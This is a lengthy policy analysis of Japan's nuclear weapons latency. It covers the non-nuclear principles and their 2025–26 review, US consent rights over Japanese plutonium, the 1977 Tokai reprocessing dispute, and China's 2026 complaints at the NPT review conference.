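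The disclosures showed that Japan's leaders would repeat their promise not to allow nuclear weapons into the country while breaking it, so the promise now has almost no value as evidence. It multiplies the odds an observer gives to Japan cheating by about 1, compared with 0.95 for the hypothetical pledge discussed earlier. The loss is small only because the promise was weak evidence to begin with.

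No disclosure has shown Japan breaking its promise not to build or possess nuclear weapons. A bomb programme would be much harder to hide than the nuclear secret that officials kept for 50 years, though a suspicious neighbour might reason that they could hide that too. A few senior officials could keep quiet about an American ship's cargo, but a bomb programme would need engineers, workshops and plutonium that the IAEA counts.

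The secret studies are in some ways better evidence than the public promise. They were not written to impress a foreign audience, so their conclusion that a bomb would make Japan less safe was probably sincere. The foreign ministry's 1969 paper, which favoured keeping the capability, was also internal, so it is strong evidence of hedging at that time. Together, these documents suggest that officials thought a bomb was a bad idea in the circumstances of 1970 but wanted to be able to reconsider. Much of the studies' case against a bomb depended on keeping American protection, so it would be weaker if that protection failed.

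### The people who could block a bomb

Political scientists define a "veto player" as someone who must agree before a policy can change. Jacques Hymans applied the idea to Japan in *Veto Players, Nuclear Energy, and Nonproliferation* (2011). A small group controlled Japan's nuclear policy in the 1950s, but rival ministries, advisory commissions, private power companies and the governors of prefectures with nuclear plants have all since gained some ability to block decisions. Hymans argued that this made nuclear policy very hard to change in any direction, including towards a bomb. So, in his view, foreign analysts who looked only at Japan's plutonium and technology overestimated how quickly it could build one.

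The Rokkasho plant gives this argument some support. Successive governments have wanted it, but it is still unfinished, partly because of a regulator that the cabinet could not simply overrule, and a bomb would have many more opponents than a fuel plant.

In *Why Japan Will Not Go Nuclear (Yet)* (2007), Llewelyn Hughes took a more conditional view. He thought Japan could overcome its formal legal barriers, so he gave more weight to the American security guarantee and domestic politics. On this view, the obstacles could weaken as circumstances changed.

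A crisis could make consent to a bomb much more likely, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose a bomb needs the consent of ten people or organisations, and each has an 80% chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten agree is only 11% (0.8^10). If a frightening event, such as the collapse of the American alliance, raises each one's chance of agreeing to 95%, the chance that all ten agree rises to 60%. If the government also bypasses five of them, the chance that the rest all agree is 77%. The real chance could be higher still, because people facing the same threat tend to change their minds together.

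A government in a hurry could probably bypass some of these domestic obstacles. Power companies and governors have their greatest influence over building and running commercial plants, but a small weapons programme could start with plutonium that Japan has already separated. About 4.4 tonnes of it is at sites run by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, a state body that would find it harder than a private company to refuse government instructions.

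Japan recently lifted a lesser restriction, its ban on exporting lethal weapons. The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which has governed for most of the period since 1955, depended for years on a coalition with Komeito, a party cautious about arms exports. It now governs with the more hawkish Japan Innovation Party. Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026), citing Asahi Shimbun, reports that the cabinet passed a resolution in April 2026 that in principle allows such exports. In a poll conducted that June and July, 53% of respondents wanted to keep the old ban or have the government reconsider the new policy. Building a bomb would be a much bigger step than exporting missiles, but the episode shows that a cabinet can drop a decades-old peace policy that had seemed firm, against majority opinion, once a coalition partner no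 longer stands in the way.

Hymans's argument is still persuasive in an emergency. A crisis may weaken people's objections, but it also leaves the government less time to overcome those that remain. A reluctant laboratory director or a lawsuit that delayed the work by only three months could give other governments enough time to notice and respond. The obstacles are also convincing to outsiders because Japan did not create them to reassure anyone. They grew out of disputes about money, safety and local power, which a foreign government can follow in the newspapers. But it cannot learn from those disputes how the same people would behave if they thought the country was in danger.

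### The review of 2025 and 2026

The current National Security Strategy, adopted in 2022, states that Japan's policy of following the three principles will not change. Takaichi, a minister at the time, asked the officials drafting the strategy to remove the word "adhere", according to Newtalk's *日本考慮增加緊急例外條款* (2026), a Taiwanese account of Sankei Shimbun reporting. In a 2024 book, she called the ban on introducing nuclear weapons unrealistic for a country that expects American nuclear protection.

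On 11 November 2025, an opposition lawmaker asked the prime minister whether the next strategy would keep the non-nuclear principles. She answered, "I cannot make a definitive statement", and added that the government still followed them as a policy guideline (Reuters, *Japan PM wavers on nuclear arms question in sign of possible shift*, 2025). Nine days later, her party's policy chief, Takayuki Kobayashi, said that the party would discuss security "without any sacred cows" (Ryall, *Japan debates nuclear policy amid China, N. Korea threats*, 2025). On 26 November, she told the Diet that Japan upheld the principles and that she had not explicitly ordered a review of them.

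On 18 December a senior official, whom news outlets identified only as someone from the prime minister's office, told reporters that Japan should possess nuclear weapons because of its worsening security environment. According to Jiji Press' *Senior Japan Official Backs Possession of Nuclear Weapons* (2025), the official also said that Takaichi's government would find it difficult to review nuclear policy because the political risks were high and there was no national debate, and that Takaichi seemed to have no intention of changing any of the principles.

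Her chief spokesman, Minoru Kihara, responded the next day that the government was firmly maintaining the principles "as a policy". Jiji Press' *Japan Reaffirms Commitment to Three Non-Nuclear Principles* (2025) reports that he also ruled out nuclear sharing, in which Japan would host American nuclear weapons.

Takaichi's party, the LDP, won a landslide in an early election in February 2026. In June both coalition parties submitted proposals for the new strategy. The LDP's did not mention the non-nuclear principles, according to Kawasaki, while the Japan Innovation Party's asked for a "realistic review" of the ban on bringing nuclear weapons into Japan. The smaller party may have been speaking partly for the prime minister. One of its members told the Mainichi Shimbun that Takaichi's office had urged the party to "go a step further" than the LDP could, according to Xinhua's *Japan PM's Office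 pressed JIP to go further in calling for review* (2026).

On 5 November Kyodo News reported that the leading option was to keep all three principles and write an emergency exception into the strategy. Jiji Press's *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026) gave the same account five days later from its own sources. It also traced the exception to an answer Okada gave the Diet in 2010. He said that if Japan could not ensure its security without allowing a temporary visit by a nuclear-armed American ship, the government of the day would have to stake its political future on a decision and explain it to the public. Every government since, including Takaichi's, has accepted this answer. The Nagasaki broadcaster NCC's *核「持ち込ませず」に例外明記案* (2026) reported that a senior official wanted the strategy to express the idea in the current government's own words.

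The LDP remains divided over an exception. Several members were cautious about one when the party's security panel met on 1 December, according to a TV Asahi report cited in China News Service's *日本推动修订"安保三文件"引批评* (2026). On 6 December, Kobayashi said on a Japanese programme that he had not ruled one out, according to CCTV's *日本在野党高层强调应坚持"无核三原则"* (2026). Kommersant's *Беспринципная политика* (2026) reported the same day that the government still planned to adopt the new strategy by the end of the year.

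Public opinion will probably affect the wording more than the outcome, because keeping the principles and adding an exception would let the government tell the majority who support them that nothing has changed. Xinhua's *76 pct in Japan support upholding 3 nonnuclear principles* (2026) reports, citing Kyodo News, that 76% of respondents in the poll from June and July supported upholding the principles. A Nikkei poll in December 2025 had found only 46% in favor of upholding them and 39% in favor of a review. The two polls may have asked different questions, so the gap is weak evidence that opinion shifted.

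### American weapons in port and a Japanese bomb

If an American submarine brought nuclear missiles into a Japanese port, the missiles would stay under American control. Japan would gain no plutonium or bomb-making skill, its breakout time would not change, and the NPT and the Atomic Energy Basic Act would still forbid it from building a weapon. News reports that Japan may "abandon" its non-nuclear principles often blur the distinction between letting American weapons in and building its own.

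The question has become practical because the United States is developing a new nuclear-armed cruise missile for its attack submarines, with deployment planned for about 2034, according to Kuramitsu. These submarines would probably visit Japan, so the government may have to decide whether a visit breaks the third principle. An emergency exception would be hard to apply. If the United States still refuses to say which vessels carry nuclear weapons, Japan's government could not keep Okada's promise to explain an exceptional visit to the public without revealing what its ally wants to conceal. If the visits became routine, the government would also struggle to justify each one as an emergency.

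Allowing such visits might make a Japanese bomb less likely. Kuramitsu argues that stronger American deterrence could reduce Japan's incentive to acquire its own nuclear weapons. A government secretly planning a national arsenal would also have less reason to use political capital to admit another country's weapons.

A reasonable counterargument concerns public attitudes more than technical capability. Tsuyoshi Yamakawa, a 90-year-old survivor of the Nagasaki bombing, told NCC that once a country makes an exception, the exception gains strength. A public that has accepted American warheads in an emergency may be readier to accept nuclear sharing, which the Japan Innovation Party wants to consider, and later perhaps a Japanese weapon. This path is far from certain, since an LDP study group rejected sharing as "unrealistic" in 2022, but each step would make it easier for a later government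 to discuss the next one.

The official's remark in December 2025 is more direct evidence of interest in a bomb than the proposed exception is, since it shows that at least one person in the prime minister's office favours building one. But the official thought this was politically unfeasible, and the government disowned the idea within a day.

Foreign governments would have much more reason for alarm if Japan dropped either of the first two principles, amended the peaceful-purposes clause or gave notice of withdrawal from the NPT. None of the reports on the new strategy describes such a plan. The closest is Asahi Shimbun's report in November that the government might delete a reference to all three principles from the preamble to its arms export rules. The deletion would not change nuclear policy, but some in the ruling party reportedly feared it would make the government appear to take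 the principles lightly.

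## American consent rights and protection

The United States can legally veto some of what Japan does with most of its plutonium. It got this power by selling Japan nuclear fuel and reactors on conditions that outlast the sale by many years. It also promises to defend Japan, which may reduce Japan's wish for a bomb more than any inspection could. American confidence that Japan won't build one could therefore come from what inspectors find, from control over the fuel, or from the alliance.

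### How a supplier keeps control of its fuel

The United States sets the terms of nuclear trade with another country in a cooperation agreement. Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act requires each agreement to meet nine non-proliferation criteria, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019). The criteria include a promise by the buyer not to reprocess American material, or pass it to anyone else, without American approval. These approval powers are called consent rights.

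If a Japanese company burns American uranium, the United States gains consent rights over the plutonium that forms in the fuel. It also has consent rights over plutonium made from another country's uranium in a reactor supplied by the United States. The current terms are in the *Agreement for Cooperation* that the U.S. and Japanese governments signed in November 1987.

| What Japan might do with this material | What the agreement requires |
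|---|---|
| Reprocess used fuel | Both governments must agree |
| Store separated plutonium | Only at a facility both governments accept |
| Send material to another country | Both governments must agree |
| Enrich uranium to 20% or more | Both governments must agree |
| Use it for explosives or any military purpose | Forbidden |

Nuclear Regulation Authority figures show that the agreement applied to 150.1 of the 212.9 tonnes of plutonium in Japan at the end of 2025, or about 70%. Japan had 9.9 tonnes of separated plutonium at home, so at least 140 tonnes of the plutonium under the agreement must have been in used fuel. Japan also has agreements with other suppliers, and more than one agreement can apply to the same material. France's applied to 65 tonnes, Canada's to 61 tonnes and China's to 2.6 tonnes.

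American officials normally decide on each request separately. Before approving reprocessing in a country without nuclear weapons, they must find that it will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. The law requires them to give most weight to "timely warning", which means learning of a diversion early enough for diplomacy to work before the country has a bomb. This test is hard to meet for separated plutonium, because the IAEA assumes a well-prepared state could turn it into bomb parts within three weeks.

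### The quarrel over Tokai

The two governments clashed over these rights in 1977, when Japan was about to start its reprocessing plant at Tokai. A 1968 agreement required American permission. The United States had earlier urged Japan to build the plant, according to a 1980 State Department paper released through the National Security Archive. But India's 1974 nuclear test had made American officials more wary of reprocessing, and President Jimmy Carter wanted to stop the spread of separated plutonium.

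Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda saw Japan's nuclear energy goals as a matter of life and death because the country depended heavily on Middle Eastern oil. *Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility* (Smith, Holbrooke and Nye, 1977), a July memo to the secretary of state, reported that the American ambassador, Mike Mansfield, considered the Tokai reprocessing plant the most critical issue between the two countries. According to Kyodo's *U.S. withdrew opposition to Tokai plant* (2003), Mansfield pressed for a quick compromise and persuaded Carter that blocking the plant would damage relations.

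William Burr describes the bargaining in the National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (2018), a collection of declassified records. Carter's officials gave him three options:

- Run Tokai experimentally to test IAEA safeguards.
- Let it reprocess a limited amount of fuel while Japan experimented with "co-processing", which keeps the plutonium mixed with uranium.
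- Make Japan modify the plant first, so that it could do only co-processing experiments.

Carter had suggested the strictest option himself, but he approved the limited run.

The deal that September allowed Japan to reprocess up to 99 tonnes of used fuel. Each tonne held about one significant quantity of plutonium, so this was enough for roughly 100 bombs. In return, Japan postponed a plant for converting plutonium solution into oxide, although it had already paid a West German firm $5 million towards it. Japan also put off major steps towards a second, much larger reprocessing plant. The American negotiator, Gerard Smith, expected the postponement of the conversion plant to delay Japan's ability to make plutonium fuel by about two years.

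Consent rights had given Washington bargaining power, but Carter recognised that he could not impose his will on an ally. By 1980 Smith wanted to give close allies approval for years at a time. He argued that obstructing Japan would do "major damage" to relations and that Japan could already produce weapons material at Tokai.

Gerald Oplinger, on the National Security Council staff, disagreed and warned that new plants in Japan and Europe would create a surplus of several hundred tonnes of plutonium by 2000. He also thought Washington had more leverage than Smith admitted, because it controlled nearly all the fuel intended for the Japanese plant. Oplinger was broadly right about the surplus. The world had about 290 tonnes of civilian plutonium by the end of 2016, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's working group.

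Smith's approach won after Carter lost the 1980 election. In October 1981 Ronald Reagan's administration relaxed American control over Tokai, although Senator John Glenn opposed making an exception for Japan, according to the National Security Archive (2019).

### Thirty years of consent in advance

The agreement that took effect in July 1988 replaced separate permissions with what the Associated Press (1987) reported as "blanket consent". The United States approved in advance reprocessing at listed Japanese plants, shipments of used fuel to Britain and France, and the return of the separated plutonium. Japan could add a plant in its own territory by notifying the United States, which could only confirm receipt in its reply. As of 2018, no other single country had such broad American consent, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), though the Euratom group of European countries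 had received similar approval earlier.

GAO (1988), the US Congress's audit office, concluded that the arrangement did not comply with American law. It objected that advance approval would leave Washington with "no effective control" over reprocessing in Japan for the life of the agreement. It argued that nobody could promise timely warning for 30 years, because technology, safeguards and politics might all change.

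The State and Energy departments had argued that Japan would have to reassign key staff and buy special equipment abroad to build a bomb, and that the United States would notice in time. This argument was reasonable in 1987 but a weak basis for a 30-year approval. American intelligence agencies had already warned, in the CIA's *Nuclear Proliferation Trends Through 1987* (1982), that the time between producing bomb material and producing weapons was shrinking, which made old assumptions about timely warning less valid.

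The secretary of defense and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also opposed the agreement. The commission worried that 200–300 kg of plutonium a year could remain unaccounted for, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Proposed Nuclear Trade Agreement with Japan*. That is close to the 263 kg that inspectors could reliably detect from an annual balance at Rokkasho. Majorities on both congressional foreign affairs committees asked Reagan to renegotiate the agreement or submit it for explicit approval. But Congress could block it only by passing a resolution against it, and it went ahead.

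The initial term of the 1987 nuclear agreement between Japan and the United States ended in July 2018. The Japan Times (2018) reported that neither government had asked for a review, so the agreement continued, and either can now end it with six months' notice. The 1987 text already provided for this, although The Associated Press (2018) called it a new condition. Foreign Minister Taro Kono said Japan had to reduce its plutonium stock to keep the agreement stable. Two weeks later Japan adopted its ceiling on the stock.

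### What Washington could stop or take back

The United States could stop nuclear cooperation if Japan broke the agreement's main terms, seriously violated its IAEA safeguards agreement or set off a nuclear device. It could also demand the return of everything it had supplied, along with the plutonium made from it. It would first have to consult Japan and consider the economic effects, and it would have to pay fair market value for whatever it took back.

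The right to demand material back would help little in an emergency. More than 16,000 tonnes of enriched uranium in Japan fall under the agreement, most of it probably in used fuel, and moving that much radioactive material would take many years. The separated plutonium would be easier to ship, but a government that wanted it for bombs would refuse to return it.

Suspending the advance consent would be more practical. The United States may do this to prevent a significant increase in the risk of proliferation or in the threat to its own security. The decision must be made at the highest level of government and only in extreme circumstances, and the suspension must last no longer than necessary. During a suspension, Rokkasho could not lawfully reprocess American-controlled fuel. If the plant's fuel supply resembled Japan's used fuel as a whole, the plant would lose about 70% of the plutonium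 it expected to separate.

Japan could not escape these controls by ending the agreement. The ban on military use, the need for consent and the American right to demand material back would all continue. Lawyers might dispute whether the advance consent would survive, because the two governments' duty to arrange consent on "long-term, predictable" terms would also continue.

Losing American fuel would probably harm Japan less now than in 1980. The US embassy reported that year that Japan would not risk losing American enrichment services and reactor parts by opposing American policy too loudly. In 2025 only 63 of the roughly 202 tonnes of enriched uranium that Japan imported came from the United States. France supplied 72 tonnes, Britain 62 and Sweden 5. Japan could probably replace the American share in time if the other suppliers were willing. They might well refuse if Japan had broken the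 agreement in order to build a bomb, and Japan would also risk losing American military protection.

### How far Washington was reassured

American consent to reprocessing is only weak evidence that Washington trusted Japan, because officials also wanted to protect the alliance. Congress listed a security agreement with the United States among the factors officials could consider when judging proliferation risk. A finding of low risk could therefore partly reflect the alliance.

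Secret intelligence estimates are better evidence, because the analysts who wrote them had less reason to be polite. The Office of the Historian's *Prospects for Further Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* reproduces the summary of one from August 1974. The CIA, the State Department's analysts, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Army thought Japan would not start a weapons programme unless a major shift among the great powers clearly threatened its security. They compared Japan to West Germany, Sweden, Canada and Italy, where public opposition and the fear of offending allies or provoking an attack discouraged building a bomb.

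Air Force and Navy intelligence disagreed. They saw a "strong chance" that Japan's leaders would conclude they needed nuclear weapons, perhaps by the early 1980s, and thought weaker American guarantees would speed up the decision.

The majority reached its view in 1974, two years before Japan ratified the NPT and three years before comprehensive safeguards took effect. Its confidence therefore cannot have come from those safeguards, the Additional Protocol or published plutonium accounts.

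In 1982 the agencies noted that Japan could produce nuclear weapons but left it out of their discussion of potential nuclear-armed states. They explained that the political changes needed for a Japanese bomb would affect the United States so greatly that such changes were beyond the paper's scope. This suggests that the agencies did not expect a Japanese bomb soon, but they did not conclude that Japan was safe. They also warned in the paper that IAEA safeguards were losing credibility, so their apparent calm about Japan probably did not depend mainly on inspectors.

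The United States later removed some bomb material from Japan. In March 2014, President Barack Obama and Prime Minister Shinzo Abe pledged to remove all the separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium from the Fast Critical Assembly, a research facility at Tokai (The White House, 2014). The *Joint Statement by President Obama and Prime Minister Shinzo Abe of Japan* (The White House, 2016) announced on 1 April 2016 that the work was complete, ahead of schedule. The shipment included 331 kg of plutonium, which the United States and Britain had supplied, and hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Nuclear Engineering International quoted Obama calling the project the largest removal of nuclear material from any country.

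The stated aim of removing the highly enriched uranium and plutonium was to keep it away from criminals and terrorists, according to The White House's *Removal of All Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium* (2016). If Washington had mainly feared that the Japanese government would build a bomb, it would have had more reason to worry about the roughly 11 tonnes of separated plutonium still in the country. In December 2023 the two countries removed all the remaining highly enriched uranium at another research reactor facility, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. and Japan remove all highly enriched uranium from additional research reactor*. One research reactor still had to be converted to less enriched fuel.

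American officials remained uneasy about the larger plutonium stock. The Japan Times' *Senior U.S. official criticizes East Asia for nuclear reprocessing plans* (2016) reports that Assistant Secretary of State Thomas Countryman told senators in March 2016 that reprocessing had "little if any economic justification" and raised security and proliferation concerns. The record of a U.S. Senate hearing that month includes a call for a plutonium "time-out" across Asia, with a further delay at Rokkasho. NPEC's *Former Bush Officials Back East Asia Plutonium Production Pause* (2017) reports that former senior officials from both Bush administrations supported postponing Rokkasho indefinitely.

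James Acton, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2017), wanted the United States to use the approaching 2018 date as leverage. He proposed tightening Japan's loose test for surplus plutonium by allowing perhaps five years at most between separating the plutonium and using it. Japan's 2018 policy set a ceiling but no time limit.

American public statements were sometimes much warmer. In its 2016 fact sheet on the removal, the White House called Japan one of the closest American allies in the effort to reduce the use of sensitive nuclear materials at research facilities. Such praise is easy for an ally to give, so the American pressure to reduce the stock is better evidence of what Washington thought.

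Washington's remaining worries seem to have been mostly about theft, unnecessary stocks and the example Japan set for other countries. South Korea asked why it could not reprocess when Japan could. Burr found nothing in the records he had seen from the 1970s and 1980 to show whether American officials suspected Japan of keeping a weapons option. The 1974 estimate shows that some intelligence officers feared a Japanese bomb, but that fear is hard to find in the later public disputes.

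### Inspection or the alliance?

American protection, rather than transparency, may well explain why Washington has tolerated Japan's capability. *Dynamic institutionalization* holds that Japan forgoes the bomb because it trusts this protection. If Washington agrees, it has a reason besides Japan's plutonium accounts to expect restraint. It can also threaten to withdraw fuel, consent or protection if Japan starts to seek the bomb.

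But the alliance alone does not explain Japan's special treatment. In the mid-1980s the United States gave Sweden, Norway and Finland advance consent to reprocess fuel in Britain and France, but the three countries still needed separate approval to bring the plutonium home. Norway was an American ally, yet it received the same terms as Sweden and Finland, which were not allies. South Korea was also an ally and was under IAEA safeguards, but it could not reprocess at all.

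American officials gave Japan broader rights partly because it had a large, advanced nuclear programme and said it needed plutonium for future reactors. The Nordic countries are an imperfect comparison because they may never have wanted to reprocess at home. South Korea is a stronger counterexample. The 1982 intelligence paper recorded pressure within the country to acquire sensitive nuclear plants, but South Korea's alliance with the United States and its safeguards had not been enough to gain it the rights Japan had.

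American leverage also depends partly on inspection, because Washington must learn of a violation before it can respond.

Two kinds of evidence would help separate the effects of protection and transparency:

- **Intelligence estimates from before and after changes in transparency.** If American analysts became more confident after Japan accepted comprehensive safeguards in 1977 or the Additional Protocol in 1999, while the alliance stayed much the same, transparency would deserve some credit. A loss of confidence after the Tokai shortfalls became public would point the same way.
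- **Estimates from a time when American protection weakened but inspections continued unchanged.** If analysts then thought a Japanese bomb more likely, that would support the alliance explanation.

Little of this evidence is public. Some records from the start of the Reagan-era negotiations are now available, but in 2018 the National Security Archive said the internal record of those talks was still classified. The best available evidence suggests that the alliance was the main reason for American confidence about Japan's future choices, because most analysts were already confident before the main transparency measures existed, but it does not show how much those measures later added to that confidence.

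Japan's latency may also have strengthened American protection, if Albessard is right that Tokyo uses that latency as leverage over Washington. The political scientist Tristan Volpe examined this kind of bargaining in the article *Atomic Leverage* (2017). Burr cites it for the possibility that Prime Minister Sato considered using a nuclear option to gain concessions over Okinawa's return to Japanese rule.

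Such leverage could also backfire, because Washington could respond by suspending its consent to reprocessing instead of offering more protection.

The Tokai records give this theory little support. In the declassified talks, Japanese officials cited their energy needs and their right to peaceful nuclear power, and the Americans who wanted to compromise feared damage to the alliance. Nobody in Burr's account explicitly threatened to build a bomb. An unspoken threat might leave no written trace, so the records cannot rule it out. Stronger evidence for the theory would be Japanese documents showing that leaders kept nuclear options open to win American commitments, or American documents showing that officials strengthened those commitments because they feared a Japanese bomb.

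## How far China and South Korea were reassured

China and South Korea have less influence over Japan's nuclear programme than the United States, and a Japanese bomb could threaten both of them directly. Neither government publishes its estimates of that danger, so outsiders have to infer them mainly from each government's actions.

A reassured neighbour would complain less about Japan's plutonium, be satisfied with existing IAEA inspections, and not cite the stockpile as a reason to arm itself. These signs can mislead, because a worried government may keep quiet to protect trade, and an unworried one may complain to embarrass a rival.

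China complained loudly about Japan's plutonium in 2014 and 2026, and in 2026 it also asked for extra inspections. In the statements described below, it did not use Japan's plutonium to justify its own nuclear build-up. This is weak evidence that China was reassured, because it has other reasons to expand its arsenal, above all its rivalry with the United States.

### From the 1992 shipment to the 2014 campaign

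In November 1992 a Japanese ship, the Akatsuki Maru, left France with more than a tonne of separated plutonium for Japan's reactor programme. Countries near its possible routes objected, mainly because they feared an accident or an attack at sea. At the time, Japan planned to separate and use tens of tonnes of plutonium over the following decades, and until 1994 its neighbours had no published account of the plutonium it already held.

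China was fairly cooperative in the same period. It helped draft the nine-country plutonium guidelines and adopted them alongside Japan in 1997. This suggests that Beijing was willing to treat plutonium as a technical matter, though Chinese officials may still have worried about Japan in private.

By early 2014, relations between China and Japan were much worse. They were disputing islands in the East China Sea, and Prime Minister Shinzo Abe had just visited the Yasukuni shrine, which honours Japan's war dead, including convicted war criminals. News then broke that the United States was pressing Japan to give up 331 kg of research plutonium, much of it weapons-grade. On 17 February the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, Hua Chunying, urged Japan to return the material and bring the rest of its stock into line with its needs.

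Hua also said Japan's stock broke IAEA regulations requiring countries to balance supply and demand, according to Xinhua's *China questions Japan on weapons grade plutonium* (2014). The claim overstated the 1997 guidelines, which ask governments only to take that balance into account.

China kept pressing Japan for weeks. On 21 February Hua announced that China had lodged a formal diplomatic complaint with Japan, as Xinhua's *Japan urged to explain nuclear material storage* (2014) reported. Four days later she asked Tokyo to state its position on Japanese calls for nuclear weapons. China Daily's *Japan's pro-nuke voices worry world* (2014) reported her remarks alongside the 331 kg, another 44 tonnes of reactor plutonium, and the views of Toshio Tamogami, a former head of Japan's air force who wanted Japan to have nuclear weapons.

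China continued its campaign after reports that Japan would hand over the 331 kg. On 28 February another spokesman said that Japan still had to explain its stockpile and also raised highly enriched uranium, according to Xinhua's *China wants explanation of Japan nuclear stockpile* (2014). When Japan and the United States announced their deal in March, China welcomed it but complained that Japan still held far more sensitive material than it needed. In October 2015 China's disarmament ambassador, Fu Cong, took the complaint to the United Nations General Assembly's disarmament committee.

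The specialist website Arms Control Wonk (2014) explained the timing by saying that a Japan full of weapons-grade material suited China's argument that Abe meant to rearm and threaten his neighbours.

China's complaints were largely consistent, since Hua had asked about the surplus on the first day and only the uranium was added later. Japan's concession seems to have ended the complaint about the research plutonium. Japan finished sending that plutonium to the United States in 2016, and ten years later China's main document on the subject did not mention it. By contrast, more than a decade of published accounts and clean IAEA conclusions had not ended the complaint about the rest of the stock.

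### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

The next dispute was about Japan's statements rather than its plutonium. In November 2025 Prime Minister Takaichi declined to promise that Japan's new security strategy would keep the non-nuclear principles. On 14 November the Chinese spokesman Lin Jian called her government's statements ambiguous and said that China was "seriously concerned", according to CCTV+'s *China-FM Briefing/Japan* (2025). He also objected that Japanese officials had not ruled out nuclear-powered submarines. The two governments were already quarrelling over Takaichi's remark that an attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan. The unnamed Japanese official's call for nuclear weapons followed in December.

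China took its case to the 2026 NPT review conference, which opened in New York on 27 April. The treaty's members hold these conferences every few years to assess how it is working. On 29 April Sun Xiaobo, head of arms control at the Chinese Foreign Ministry, promised to "resolutely prevent Japan from acquiring nuclear weapons". Another Chinese delegate said Japan's pursuit of them had become "a reality rather than a potential threat" since Takaichi took office, according to Jiji Press' *China Vows to Block Japan's N-Arms Possession at NPT Meeting*.

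China's Foreign Ministry makes the full case in its *Working Paper on the Issue of Japan's Nuclear Armament* (2026). The paper begins with Takaichi and the unnamed official, then covers Japan's secret nuclear weapons research during the Second World War and a 2013 book in which Tamogami set out a plan for a Japanese arsenal. China then says that Japan's present capability leaves it "only inches away from crossing the nuclear threshold".

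China claims that Japan holds far more plutonium than it needs, and supports this in a footnote with Japan's own figures. Japan's Cabinet Office reported in August 2025 that the country had 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2024, with 8.6 tonnes in Japan, 21.7 in Britain and 14.1 in France. China adds the 191 tonnes of plutonium still inside Japan's used fuel.

China asked the conference to discuss Japan as an important issue and to do the following:

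- Urge Japan to reaffirm the NPT and the non-nuclear principles, and to forgo nuclear submarines and the hosting of American nuclear weapons.
- Call for a clear timetable for ending the imbalance between Japan's supply of sensitive nuclear material and its demand.
- Ask the IAEA to take account of what states say and do, and to inspect Japan more often and more intensively.
- Call on other countries to be cautious about nuclear energy cooperation with Japan.
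- Urge Japan to accept long-term international supervision of the water it releases from the Fukushima plant.

Japan replied several times. On 4 May its delegate told the conference that all nuclear material in Japan was in peaceful use, under "exceptionally stringent" IAEA safeguards, according to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *(Main Committee II) Review Conference of the Parties* (2026). The next day Kitano (2026), in *Statement delivered by H.E. Ambassador KITANO Mitsuru*, said China's paper contained "unsubstantiated claims and numerous errors". He pointed out that Japan's plutonium stock had shrunk since it adopted a reduction policy in 2018, and that China had stopped in 2017 following the guidelines on reporting civil plutonium.

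Japan gave its fullest answer at the IAEA's governing board on 11 June. Kaifu (2026), in *Statement by Ambassador KAIFU Atsushi at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, relied on the IAEA's broader conclusion. He said that Japan published more than the guidelines required, and that only one of the nine participants, a nuclear-weapon state, had stopped reporting. He asked where the call for closer scrutiny of Japan came from.

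The conference ended on 22 May without settling the matter. It was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes this mainly to a dispute over Iran. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) describes the last day in detail and does not list Japan's plutonium among the points that blocked agreement. China had put its complaint on record, but without an agreed document it is impossible to tell how many other governments would have supported extra inspections.

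China kept complaining over the summer but put less emphasis on plutonium. On 30 July its defence ministry responded to remarks by Japan's defence minister by calling Japanese nuclear ambition "a red line that should never be crossed", according to Xinhua's *China says Japan's nuclear ambition is "red line"* (2026). On 6 August, the anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing, Lin spoke of wartime aggression, military spending and the official who wanted Japan to have nuclear weapons. China Daily's *Japan urged to fulfill nuclear non-proliferation obligations* (2026) does not report any mention of the stockpile.

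### Which claims inspectors could settle

China's paper mixes claims that inspectors can check with others that no inspection could settle.

| China's claim | What is known | Could inspectors settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan owned 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2024 | It matches Japan's published account | Largely, by measuring the material |
| Japan has an operational reprocessing plant | Incorrect: one plant is closing and the other is unfinished | Yes |
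| Japan's stock is far beyond its civilian needs | Depends on how long plutonium may wait for use | No, this is a question of policy |
| Japan is "inches away" from a bomb | Estimates of its breakout time range from months to years | Only partly, since weapons design can leave no nuclear traces |
| Japan has a strong intention to seek nuclear weapons | One unnamed official favoured them, and the government disowned the idea | No |
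| Japan's surrender terms in 1945 forbid industries that would let it rearm | A dispute about law and history | No |

Kitano did not list the errors he had in mind, but the claim about an operational plant is one. Another is the claim that Japan "consistently manufactures" surplus plutonium. Japan separated none in 2025, and its total stock was almost 3 tonnes smaller at the end of 2024 than at the end of 2017. China could have found this decline by comparing the account it cited with an earlier one.

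The phrase "inches away" also fits poorly with China's own evidence. Tamogami's plan, as China summarises it, would have taken up to 20 years to produce an independent arsenal. A crude device would take much less time, but a plan that long does little to show that Japan is about to have nuclear weapons.

China's legal argument is also weak. China says that Japan's "statements and actions" on possessing nuclear weapons seriously violate international law. The NPT bars Japan from making or acquiring nuclear weapons, or accepting help to make them, but it does not bar an official from saying that Japan should have them, even if the remark alarms a neighbour. The treaty also allows reprocessing for peaceful purposes under safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with China's broad reading of the surrender terms.

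The request for a timetable is much stronger. Experts friendly to Japan, including the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's working group and James Acton, have asked for something similar. Kitano and Kaifu answered by repeating that Japan holds no plutonium without a specific purpose. That does not answer the objection, because an owner can state a purpose and keep postponing the use. Kitano also said that Japan "uses most of its plutonium stockpile" as reactor fuel. Most of the stockpile is meant for fuel, but Japan's reactors irradiated none of it in 2024 or 2025.

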